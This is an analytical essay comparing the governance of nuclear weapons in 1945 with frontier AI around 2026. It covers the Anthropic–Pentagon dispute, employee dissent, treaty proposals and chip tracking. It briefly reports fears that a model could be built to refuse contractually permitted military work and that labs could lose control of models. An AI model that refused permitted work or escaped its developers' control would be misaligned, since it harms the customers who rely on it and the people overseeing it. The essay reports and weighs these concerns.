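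## Who decides how AI is used, 2018–2026

OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra because it owned the model and had not yet sold it to anyone. A company that sells a model to an army has less control over it, and its own staff may oppose the sale, as Google employees opposed the company's Project Maven contract with the Pentagon in 2018.

### Google and Project Maven

The US defence department started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out vehicles and people, and Google supplied some of it. Most of Google's staff learned of the contract in early 2018. That April more than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned.

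In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Pichai then published principles in which the company promised not to develop weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity.

Google's employees got much more than the Chicago physicists did in 1945, but they did not stop Project Maven. Palantir and other companies took over the work, and American forces now use Maven to help find targets. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance. Explaining the change, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and another executive said that democracies should lead AI development.

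When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis and his co-founders reportedly got Google to promise not to use their technology for military purposes. None of the physicists who wrote to governments in 1939 and 1940 asked for anything similar. DeepMind's founders asked when they had the most bargaining power, but they depended on Google to keep the promise, and Hassabis himself later changed his mind about military use.

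### The uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic chose to work with the military. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Talks about a wider rollout broke down that September.

The dispute became public in February 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks, where Claude helped with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He accepted that the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, makes military decisions and private companies do not. But he would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or in fully autonomous weapons, which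 choose and attack targets with no person involved.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and he said the department had turned down an offer of joint research to improve the models. He objected to surveillance on democratic grounds. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei conceded that some of this is legal, but said that was because the law had not kept up with AI.

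Anthropic claims a right to refuse lawful uses as well as unlawful ones. Oppenheimer's panel said in 1945 that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. By that standard, Anthropic's refusal over weapons is easier to defend than its refusal over surveillance. A model's reliability is a technical question that Anthropic knows more about than its customer does, while how much surveillance a democracy should allow is a political question that AI engineers have no special knowledge of. But sellers don't normally need special knowledge to refuse a sale.

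The Pentagon held that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose. This position has some merit, since a commander in the middle of an operation can't stop to ask a supplier whether the contract covers the next step. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that it may not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

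According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. The Act, a law from 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats Claude as essential. They are in tension but not quite contradictory, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the customer can't do without it.

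### Two court rulings

The government carried out the second threat on 27 February and 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label historically used for foreign adversaries. They also told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The armed forces meanwhile kept using Claude in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

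The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the company won four of its five claims. Lin found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond first.

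The government had argued that Anthropic might keep a back door into models running on secret systems, but Lin found that the company had no such access. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also thought the government had not acted as if it feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology, and officials were still discussing sensitive work with its Mythos model.

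The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department gets AI "during an active military conflict" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse work the contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant under this law.

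Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a supplier that is open about its limits and enforces them honestly is not a supply chain risk under this law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems closer to what most people would understand by the phrase. Unlike a saboteur, who hides what a product will do, Anthropic announced its limits in advance and left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. Still, an honest restriction can fail a user at a bad moment if the two sides disagree about what it covers.

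The two courts differed over how far the government may go beyond switching suppliers, but their disagreement was limited. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law in their case did not require a bad motive. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits or the Pentagon to buy Claude with those limits in place.

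As of early December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In September, officials planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

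It is still not entirely clear what the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms of service rule out battlefield management and weapons development. In February, Amodei had named only two exceptions and had listed operational planning among Claude's existing uses. Either Anthropic's terms are stricter than Amodei's statement implied, or Michael was describing them loosely.

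OpenAI's contracts make the Pentagon's case against Anthropic look weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts with the department don't allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it punished Anthropic for wanting. The two companies' contracts may differ in ways the public can't see, such as who decides whether a system counts as directing a weapon. But the difference in treatment fits Lin's finding that Anthropic's offence was to argue in public.

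### A private company that owned the bomb

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues for the Pentagon's position. The firm is an interested party because it has invested in OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril, although its website describes such posts as their authors' own views. Torenberg asks the reader to imagine being President Truman in mid-1945, with an invasion of Japan ahead and casualty estimates in the millions. Oppenheimer telephones. In this version he runs the McBombalds Corporation, a private weapons and fast-food company that has just tested an atomic bomb.

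Truman wants to buy the two bombs in stock. Oppenheimer replies that his board is not comfortable with using them on cities. He offers either a demonstration over an uninhabited area or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near any large population. McBombalds will keep its own bombs, which it can use without the switch, and Oppenheimer assures the president that his colleagues can be trusted.

Torenberg admits that the right answer isn't obvious, but he argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, somebody has to control its military use. He fairly asks those who object to government control to explain why anyone else deserves that power. The detail about McBombalds keeping its own bombs is also apt, because Anthropic has fuller access to its models than any customer does.

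But Torenberg's story makes Anthropic's refusal look more extreme than it was. McBombalds refuses to allow the bomb's main use and has no competitors, so Truman must accept its terms or seize the company. Anthropic accepted most military uses and refused two, and the Pentagon could go to its rivals. McBombalds's conditions are also less absurd than they sound, since most of the scientists in the Chicago poll of July 1945 wanted some kind of demonstration first. Torenberg makes their opinion easier to dislike by giving it to an arrogant company.

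The thought experiment shows that private ownership could have changed the decision in 1945. If Szilard's company had owned the bomb, he might have forced Truman to listen. Even if he was right about Hiroshima, private control might not have been good, because the next owner might have wanted to use the bomb when the president did not.

### Company heads and state ownership

Gibbons objects that the heads of AI companies have sole authority over a technology they call dangerous, without a mandate from the public. "Sole authority" is a term from nuclear policy, where it means that an American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Many people find this alarming, but voters at least choose the president.

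The companies' authority has limits. The June export control barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes. But before release, a company decides almost alone what to build, what the model will refuse and who gets it first. Amodei told Bloomberg that some of the first companies to try one of Anthropic's models had called it a super weapon and begged him not to release it, a decision that was Anthropic's to make.

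Elections did not give the public much control over the bomb. Truman became president when Roosevelt died, and most members of Congress did not know the weapon existed, so nobody could hold him to account before he used it. Thayer wants people accountable to the public to set the terms of war. The dispute with Anthropic gave the public some chance to hold decision-makers to account, because both sides had to explain themselves.

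Daalder goes further and wants governments to own the technology. He notes that no government lets a company own or sell nuclear weapons, and that the United States was at war to stop even a state, Iran, from building one. He suggests that Amodei should have sold Anthropic to the European Union instead of listing it on the stock market, because the EU takes regulation seriously. He calls the idea outlandish himself, and it is hard to see how it could happen. In November investors valued Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars, several times the EU's yearly budget, and the US government, which would not let foreigners use two of the company's models, would be unlikely to let them buy the company.

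Daalder is right that countries have handled the bomb through state ownership. This has kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, but it did nothing to restrain their use in 1945, when the government that owned them wanted to use them. A government that owned Claude could likewise use it for surveillance without asking anyone.

### What developers and legislators have proposed

Amodei has said he is uneasy about how quickly and accidentally power has concentrated in companies like his (Fortune, 2026). In a Bloomberg interview, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he identified with Szilard rather than Oppenheimer and called for checks and balances.

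He described his proposed checks the same day, 10 June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, with safeguards against political favouritism. He based the proposal on the agency that certifies American aircraft. He added that the strongest systems might later, "perhaps relatively soon", resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

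People on both sides quote Amodei as saying that AI already belongs in the same category as nuclear weapons, Torenberg to argue that the government must have it and Daalder to argue that the state should own it. When discussing safety rules, Amodei said the comparison would apply in the future. But in the same essay he wrote that AI would reset world politics as nuclear weapons did, perhaps more so, and that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Given that description, it isn't surprising that the army wants AI without conditions.

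In the essay, Amodei also answered the complaint that Anthropic was making law by contract. He asked for legislation on both disputed uses, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, a way for courts or other overseers to switch such weapons off, and an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data. If Congress passed this, Anthropic's private refusals would matter much less. He also wrote that AI could not safely be left entirely to governments or companies. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would say strict rules would protect Anthropic's dominance. They may have a point, since a large company can afford tests that a small one cannot.

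Employees of frontier AI labs made their own proposal on 28 July in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatories worried that AI systems doing AI research would speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for a slowdown (Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

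The AI employees asked a government to take more power over their industry, and their managers agreed, whereas Szilard asked a government to hold back and his own managers kept his petition from the president. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Amodei among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped to shape the wording, and that Sam Altman had already raised the subject at the White House. This support from the top gives the letter influence in Washington, but it also means the letter can't show what employees would say against their employers' wishes.

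A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is tougher than anything the companies have suggested, with penalties modelled on nuclear law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who makes an atomic weapon without authorisation faces at least 25 years in prison. Such penalties suit an offence that is easy to recognise, such as building a bomb, but a court might struggle to tell whether a company's new model is the kind the law forbids.

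### Dissent inside the companies

Employees of AI companies have also protested military use. During the Anthropic dispute, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter against the Pentagon's demands while their employers were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their argument that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". On the Manhattan Project, General Groves' rules kept physicists from knowing where their colleagues stood.

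People can still lose their jobs for speaking out. In a 2024 letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns publicly, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated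 with the outside evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the case would discourage open disagreement.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company can have good reasons to protect some information even from a trusted evaluator, but it can also use a real rule to get rid of awkward people. Oppenheimer's hearing left similar doubt, because he had both broken security rules and given unwelcome advice. The AI researchers could at least answer in public within days, and a competitor could hire them.

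### The position in 1945 and in 2026

| | The bomb in 1945 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The US government | Mostly investors and customers |
| Who holds the knowledge | Scientists, but the government owns the plants, patents and bombs | Several competing companies, which own their models |
| Who can refuse | Individuals can resign, and the work goes on | A company can refuse a use, and the government can buy from its rivals |
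| Whether dissent is public | No, and publishing secrets is a crime | Often, though confidentiality agreements and dismissals limit it |

AI developers are better placed than the physicists were on every point of comparison. The government had paid for the bomb and owned it, so it did not need anyone's permission to use it. In 2026 the government had to threaten and blacklist Anthropic and go to court, and after nine months it still did not have Claude on the terms it wanted, though it did get AI from other companies. Refusing therefore does more to keep a company out of work it objects to than to change what the army can do, unless the other leading companies also refuse.

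People often confuse this with other ways of losing control. In 1945 the physicists lost control of the bomb to the state. Government action has so far deprived AI companies of contracts and foreign customers, but not ownership of their models. The threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to the physicists' experience, because using it would have forced a company to supply its technology for uses it had rejected.

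Employees can also lose control over how their work is used to their employer, as happened when Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Something similar happened in 1945, when Oppenheimer stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at Los Alamos. For most people who work on AI, this matters more than what the Pentagon does, because they can sign letters and resign, but executives decide whether to sell the technology.

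Developers who publish a model's weights lose control over how people use it. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted one of Meta's open-weight models for military purposes. Meta's terms forbade this, but Meta had no way to take the model back. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it was able to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said this cost the company several hundred million dollars in revenue. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not have to consider customers, because the army did not sell the weapon.

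### Whether owners can claim the physicists' position

It is easy to see why Amodei identifies with Szilard. Both saw early where a technology was going, warned governments about it, and helped build it for fear that someone worse would get there first. But Szilard was an employee whom Groves wanted to lock up, and the government owned his inventions. Oppenheimer's panel wrote that scientists had no proprietary rights in atomic energy. Amodei and his colleagues do have such rights in Claude, and Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's seven founders together hold stakes worth about $200 billion, although they have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

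A closer match from the 1940s for the head of an AI company is Walter Carpenter, president of DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the Hanford reactors. Carpenter could have turned the work down, and DuPont hesitated before agreeing, but he had no say in the bombing of Hiroshima. DuPont took a fee of one dollar and gave up any claim to patents, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. It left Hanford after the Second World War. The head of an AI company has more power than Carpenter had, because the company also chose what to build and still owns it.

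The best reply is that competition traps the owners. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies would carry on, and "Pacing the Frontier" gave this as the reason no company could slow down alone. The argument has some force. It resembles the physicists' argument that they had to build the bomb before Germany did, yet almost all of them kept working when Germany turned out to have no bomb. Chief executives who rely on the same reasoning should be able to say what evidence about their rivals would make them stop.

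The leaders of AI companies have options that no physicist had. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and cancelled a release, and Anthropic gave up its Pentagon business over two uses of its models. Each decision took effect, though none stopped the race. An engineer at one of these companies can reasonably claim to be in something like Szilard's position, with a view about the technology but no power over it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has some power over it, so people can reasonably judge him by how he uses that power as well as by his warnings.

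## How nuclear technology and AI differ in materials, owners, uses and visible harm

Private companies, rather than governments, developed frontier AI, which is why Amodei owns part of what he builds. Critics of the nuclear comparison usually mention this difference, along with differences in what each technology needs, how easily it spreads and how much harm people have seen it do. Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made the case in Foreign Affairs in September 2026, in an essay that Minval carries in Russian translation. They think nuclear history is a good starting point, but that people who treat it as a model overrate how well nuclear controls have worked and underrate how much harder AI will be to govern.

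The differences do not all count against the same claim.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | A few kilograms of plutonium, or more of uranium-235, for each bomb | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train a model | Weakens the coercion claim, because rivals can partly make up for missing chips with better software |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own fissile material | Anyone with the file has the model | Weakens the coercion claim and strengthens the control claim |
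| Uses | Weapons, electricity, some medicine | Almost any work people do on a computer | Weakens the claim about developers, who have customers besides the army |
| Owners and money | States | Mostly companies and their investors | Weakens the claim about developers more than anything else does |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months | Weakens the coercion claim unless AI speeds up its own development, and strengthens the control claim |
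| Visible harm | Two destroyed cities | Break-ins and stolen data | Weakens the coercion claim, and the control claim a little |

The claim that dangerous systems escape careful people suffers least. Only the mildness of the harm so far counts against it.

### Materials, copying and uses

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) write that nuclear technology and AI both depend on physical things few people can get, which they consider lucky for anyone who wants to control AI. A bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model takes advanced chips. By their figures, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. They think the two technologies have no other important similarities.

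Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, give three reasons for rejecting nuclear controls as a model: AI has far more uses, its strategic value is a matter of degree, and it has no "excludable" input, meaning one that a few suppliers can keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but smugglers have got large numbers of them into China, other countries can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs.

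The biggest difference may be that AI models are easy to copy. A country that has built one bomb needs more fissile material for the next, whereas a company can duplicate a model in minutes. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them, and in the early 1990s inspectors checked its uranium accounts to make sure that none was missing. Nobody could do the same for a model, because deleting one copy doesn't show that no others exist. A country can therefore lose a lead in AI more easily than a nuclear monopoly, and control of a model is harder to regain than control of a bomb.

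Klyman and Piliero also describe a clear division between peaceful and military nuclear work that AI lacks, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They are right about AI but overstate the nuclear division. They treat reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, as having no peaceful purpose, yet France does it to make more reactor fuel. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and enriching it to power-station grade takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Oppenheimer's group rejected ordinary inspection in 1946 largely because of this overlap. Inspectors can still measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, whereas they have no instrument for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

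AI's wide range of uses gives its developers some bargaining power with governments. The army was the only customer for the first atomic bombs, while Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and still sell to its other customers.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that even one crude, old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how well it performs. Klyman and Piliero say that the advantages of AI don't level off. By contrast, a country that can already retaliate after an attack gains little from another thousand warheads. If both points are right, a small lead in AI is less useful for coercion than a small arsenal, but a very large lead could be more useful than a very large arsenal. Horowitz and Kahn allow for this possibility when they say that superintelligence might bring a lasting advantage, though in 2025 they considered it an ambiguous and unproven idea.

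### Money, owners and speed

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. American consumer prices are now about 18 times as high as in 1945, so in today's money that is

$2 billion × 18 ≈ $36 billion

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest more than $600 billion between them in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. That is nearly 17 times the cost of the entire Manhattan Project, adjusted for inflation. The gap is smaller relative to the size of the economy. The project took 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944, while $600 billion is about 1.9 per cent of today's output of roughly $32 trillion. The companies' total also includes spending on ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad.

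The whole nuclear arms race is probably a fairer comparison than its first few years. A Brookings Institution estimate, cited by the economic historian Adam Tooze in an October 2026 Financial Times column, puts American spending on the arms race at $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. That averages about $96 billion a year, or around $200 billion at today's prices. The four companies are spending about three times that much each year.

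Tooze wrote the column because the White House had linked its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. He finds the link unhelpful because it makes the present look too dignified. Brilliant scientists worked on the Manhattan Project during a war against fascism, and Oppenheimer took the moral questions seriously. Tooze thinks the present more closely resembles *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's film about the madness of nuclear deterrence, with some Wall Street greed added. Businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest are in charge. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for limits on how fast AI is developed, people immediately suspected them of trying to protect a fragile monopoly.

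The contrast is fair for the 1940s but weaker for the decades that followed. Tooze himself says that much of the $5.5 trillion went to private contractors who did their best to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would keep coming. But those contractors built weapons the government had ordered, while an AI company decides for itself what to build. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced two.

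Tooze's account of AI funding suggests another way developers could lose control over their work. AI companies first drew on the large cash reserves of technology firms and have since come to depend on Wall Street. A company that needs investors to pay for its next data centre may find it hard to stop, whatever its founders think of the risks.

Nuclear weapons change slowly. The B-52 bomber first flew in 1952 and still carries them, and a bomb from the 1960s would destroy a city about as well as a new one. The best AI model, by contrast, usually holds its lead for months at most. The leading country has to keep developing better models to stay ahead, and anyone who writes safety rules has to keep rewriting them. Governments have not worked at that speed before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect more than 16 years after President Eisenhower's 1953 plan for sharing peaceful nuclear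 technology.

### No event like Hiroshima

The two atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people by the end of 1945. Panda and LaRoche doubt that the AI break-ins of 2026 can have a similar effect on politics. The incidents worried Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and most people never noticed them in daily life. Panda and LaRoche therefore think the incidents are unlikely to create the steady pressure needed for a lasting system of oversight, and add that waiting for something worse would be too dangerous. Klyman and Piliero also hope that governments will act without a catastrophe.

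Hiroshima did less for nuclear control than this suggests. The Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of the bombing, while the memory was fresh. The treaty that governments eventually agreed on came 23 years after the bombing, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. Governments and companies have also taken some action on AI without a disaster, including the US export control on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's pauses in training. But a single government or company can reverse such steps at any time, so Panda and LaRoche may still be right about lasting oversight.

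The lack of a demonstration also makes coercion harder. In August 1945, Japan's government could send a physicist to Hiroshima to confirm what had destroyed it. A government facing a threat from an AI system that nobody has seen used has more reason to think its opponent is bluffing.

### How the treaty and the inspectors work

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Nearly every country belongs to it. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else or help others make them. All the other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, these members keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the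 five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the inspecting. It grew out of Eisenhower's speech and began work in Vienna in 1957. Its inspectors are a kind of auditor. A country declares its nuclear material, and they check the books of each plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and other removals − closing stock

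The inspectors weigh and sample material, count fuel assemblies, and leave cameras and seals in place between visits. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to discover a loss before anyone has time to turn the material into a weapon.

Accounts of nuclear material never balance exactly. If a large plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has stolen any. This uncertainty is one reason for the cameras and seals.

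Careful accounts of nuclear material also don't help if a government leaves a site out of them. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and passed its inspections while running a large secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples. The IAEA itself has little power to punish a country that cheats. Its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

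### What the record shows

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today. Panda and LaRoche think the Non-Proliferation Treaty gets too much credit for this, because many countries gave up pursuing the weapons for other reasons.

Taiwan and South Korea abandoned early programmes under intense American pressure. The United States offered them protection and access to its markets, and threatened to end military support. Libya yielded to years of American and British pressure. Sweden and Switzerland decided a bomb would cost too much. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies and began to co-operate with their neighbours, and South Africa dismantled its warheads as apartheid was ending. Panda and LaRoche also say Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. This oversimplifies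 Iraq's case, because Iraq expanded its secret work after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981.

India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first three never joined, so they did not violate it. North Korea joined, violated its terms, and announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Even China and France, two of the five recognised nuclear powers, did not join until 1992.

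The treaty can still help despite this record. A country is more likely to want a bomb if it suspects its neighbour of building one, and inspections can reduce that suspicion. It is also easier to organise pressure against a government that has broken a promise. But nobody knows how many countries would have gone without nuclear weapons even if there had been no treaty, because the countries that least wanted a bomb were probably the most willing to sign.

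The nuclear system that some people want to copy for AI is now in poor condition. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without agreement, and that the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February without a replacement. American and Israeli attacks have not made Iran bargain away its nuclear programme.

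### Proposals to copy the system for AI

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a version of the treaty under which only countries with good enough regulation at home could have powerful chips. Hatz describes two others. Members of O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits widely, and together deny chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. The "NPT+" of Emery-Xu and colleagues would allow a limited number of countries to have advanced AI, with rules on its use and a way to share the benefits with everyone else.

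All of these keep the bargain of the nuclear treaty, in which countries accept limits and get something useful in return. The bargain would be harder to strike for AI. A country can give up the bomb and still have nuclear electricity, but a country that gave up frontier AI would lose something that its companies, hospitals and army all want. Hatz notes that critics already accuse the nuclear system of dividing the world into club members and everyone else, and that an AI club could make the division worse.

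Hassabis, like Altman, has pointed to the IAEA as an example for AI. Hatz finds that most studies of an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its rules, software changes quickly and is hard to monitor, and governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is. Many of the studies propose combining parts of several institutions instead.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and co-author James McKeon complain that people in AI mix up two kinds of checking. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian. Under an arms control treaty, rivals check on each other by agreed methods, which have ranged from extremely intrusive inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to a worldwide sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests from a distance. Rules that make companies account for their chips would resemble the IAEA's work,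 but an American deal with China to slow AI down would need arms control verification. Panda and McKeon add that politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and they expect the same for AI.

Horowitz and Kahn want to give up the nuclear model altogether. They call the nuclear system an export cartel, which works only when its members control something nobody can get elsewhere. They would rather build on organisations that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the UN's aviation and telecommunications agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to the goal as well as the method.

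Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting what countries do with AI, since it is hard to limit who has it. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and the United States and China could similarly promise not to use AI to influence public opinion. Under an American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, each side warns the other about dangerous manoeuvres. A similar agreement for AI could require warnings about large training runs or serious accidents.

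Such rules would be easier to negotiate than a new treaty on chips, but also easier to break. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating the hacking promise. Rules about deliberate use also wouldn't prevent a laboratory from accidentally losing control of a model, though a duty to warn others could limit the damage.

### Tracking chips as inspectors track uranium

Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. Horowitz and Kahn, who oppose tracking chips, describe a supply chain in which the Dutch company ASML makes the essential machines, TSMC in Taiwan uses them to produce most of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia dominates the design. Uranium, by contrast, comes from mines in more than a dozen countries.

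The quantities involved also make chips easier to monitor than plutonium. The plutonium for a bomb would fit in a rucksack, while a training run with 100,000 chips needs a large building and about 150 megawatts of electricity, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Baker (2023), one of the studies in Hatz's review, concludes that checking compliance with an AI agreement might be no harder than some of the checks that have succeeded under nuclear treaties, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

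Sastry and colleagues (2024), who argue for controlling computing power, accept that the comparison with uranium has limits. According to Hatz's summary, they note that chips give off no radiation that detectors could pick up, and that someone can release a finished model's weights, which has no nuclear equivalent. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to protect model weights as well as track chips.

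Another problem is that the critical mass of plutonium is a fact of physics, whereas the number of chips a developer needs keeps falling. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, which is close to some researchers' estimates. A model that takes *N*₀ chips to train today would, after *t* years, take

*N* = *N*₀ / 3ᵗ

of the same chips. If it takes 100,000 now, it will take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. A limit that covers every dangerous project today would soon miss some of them. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but eventually they would be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses.

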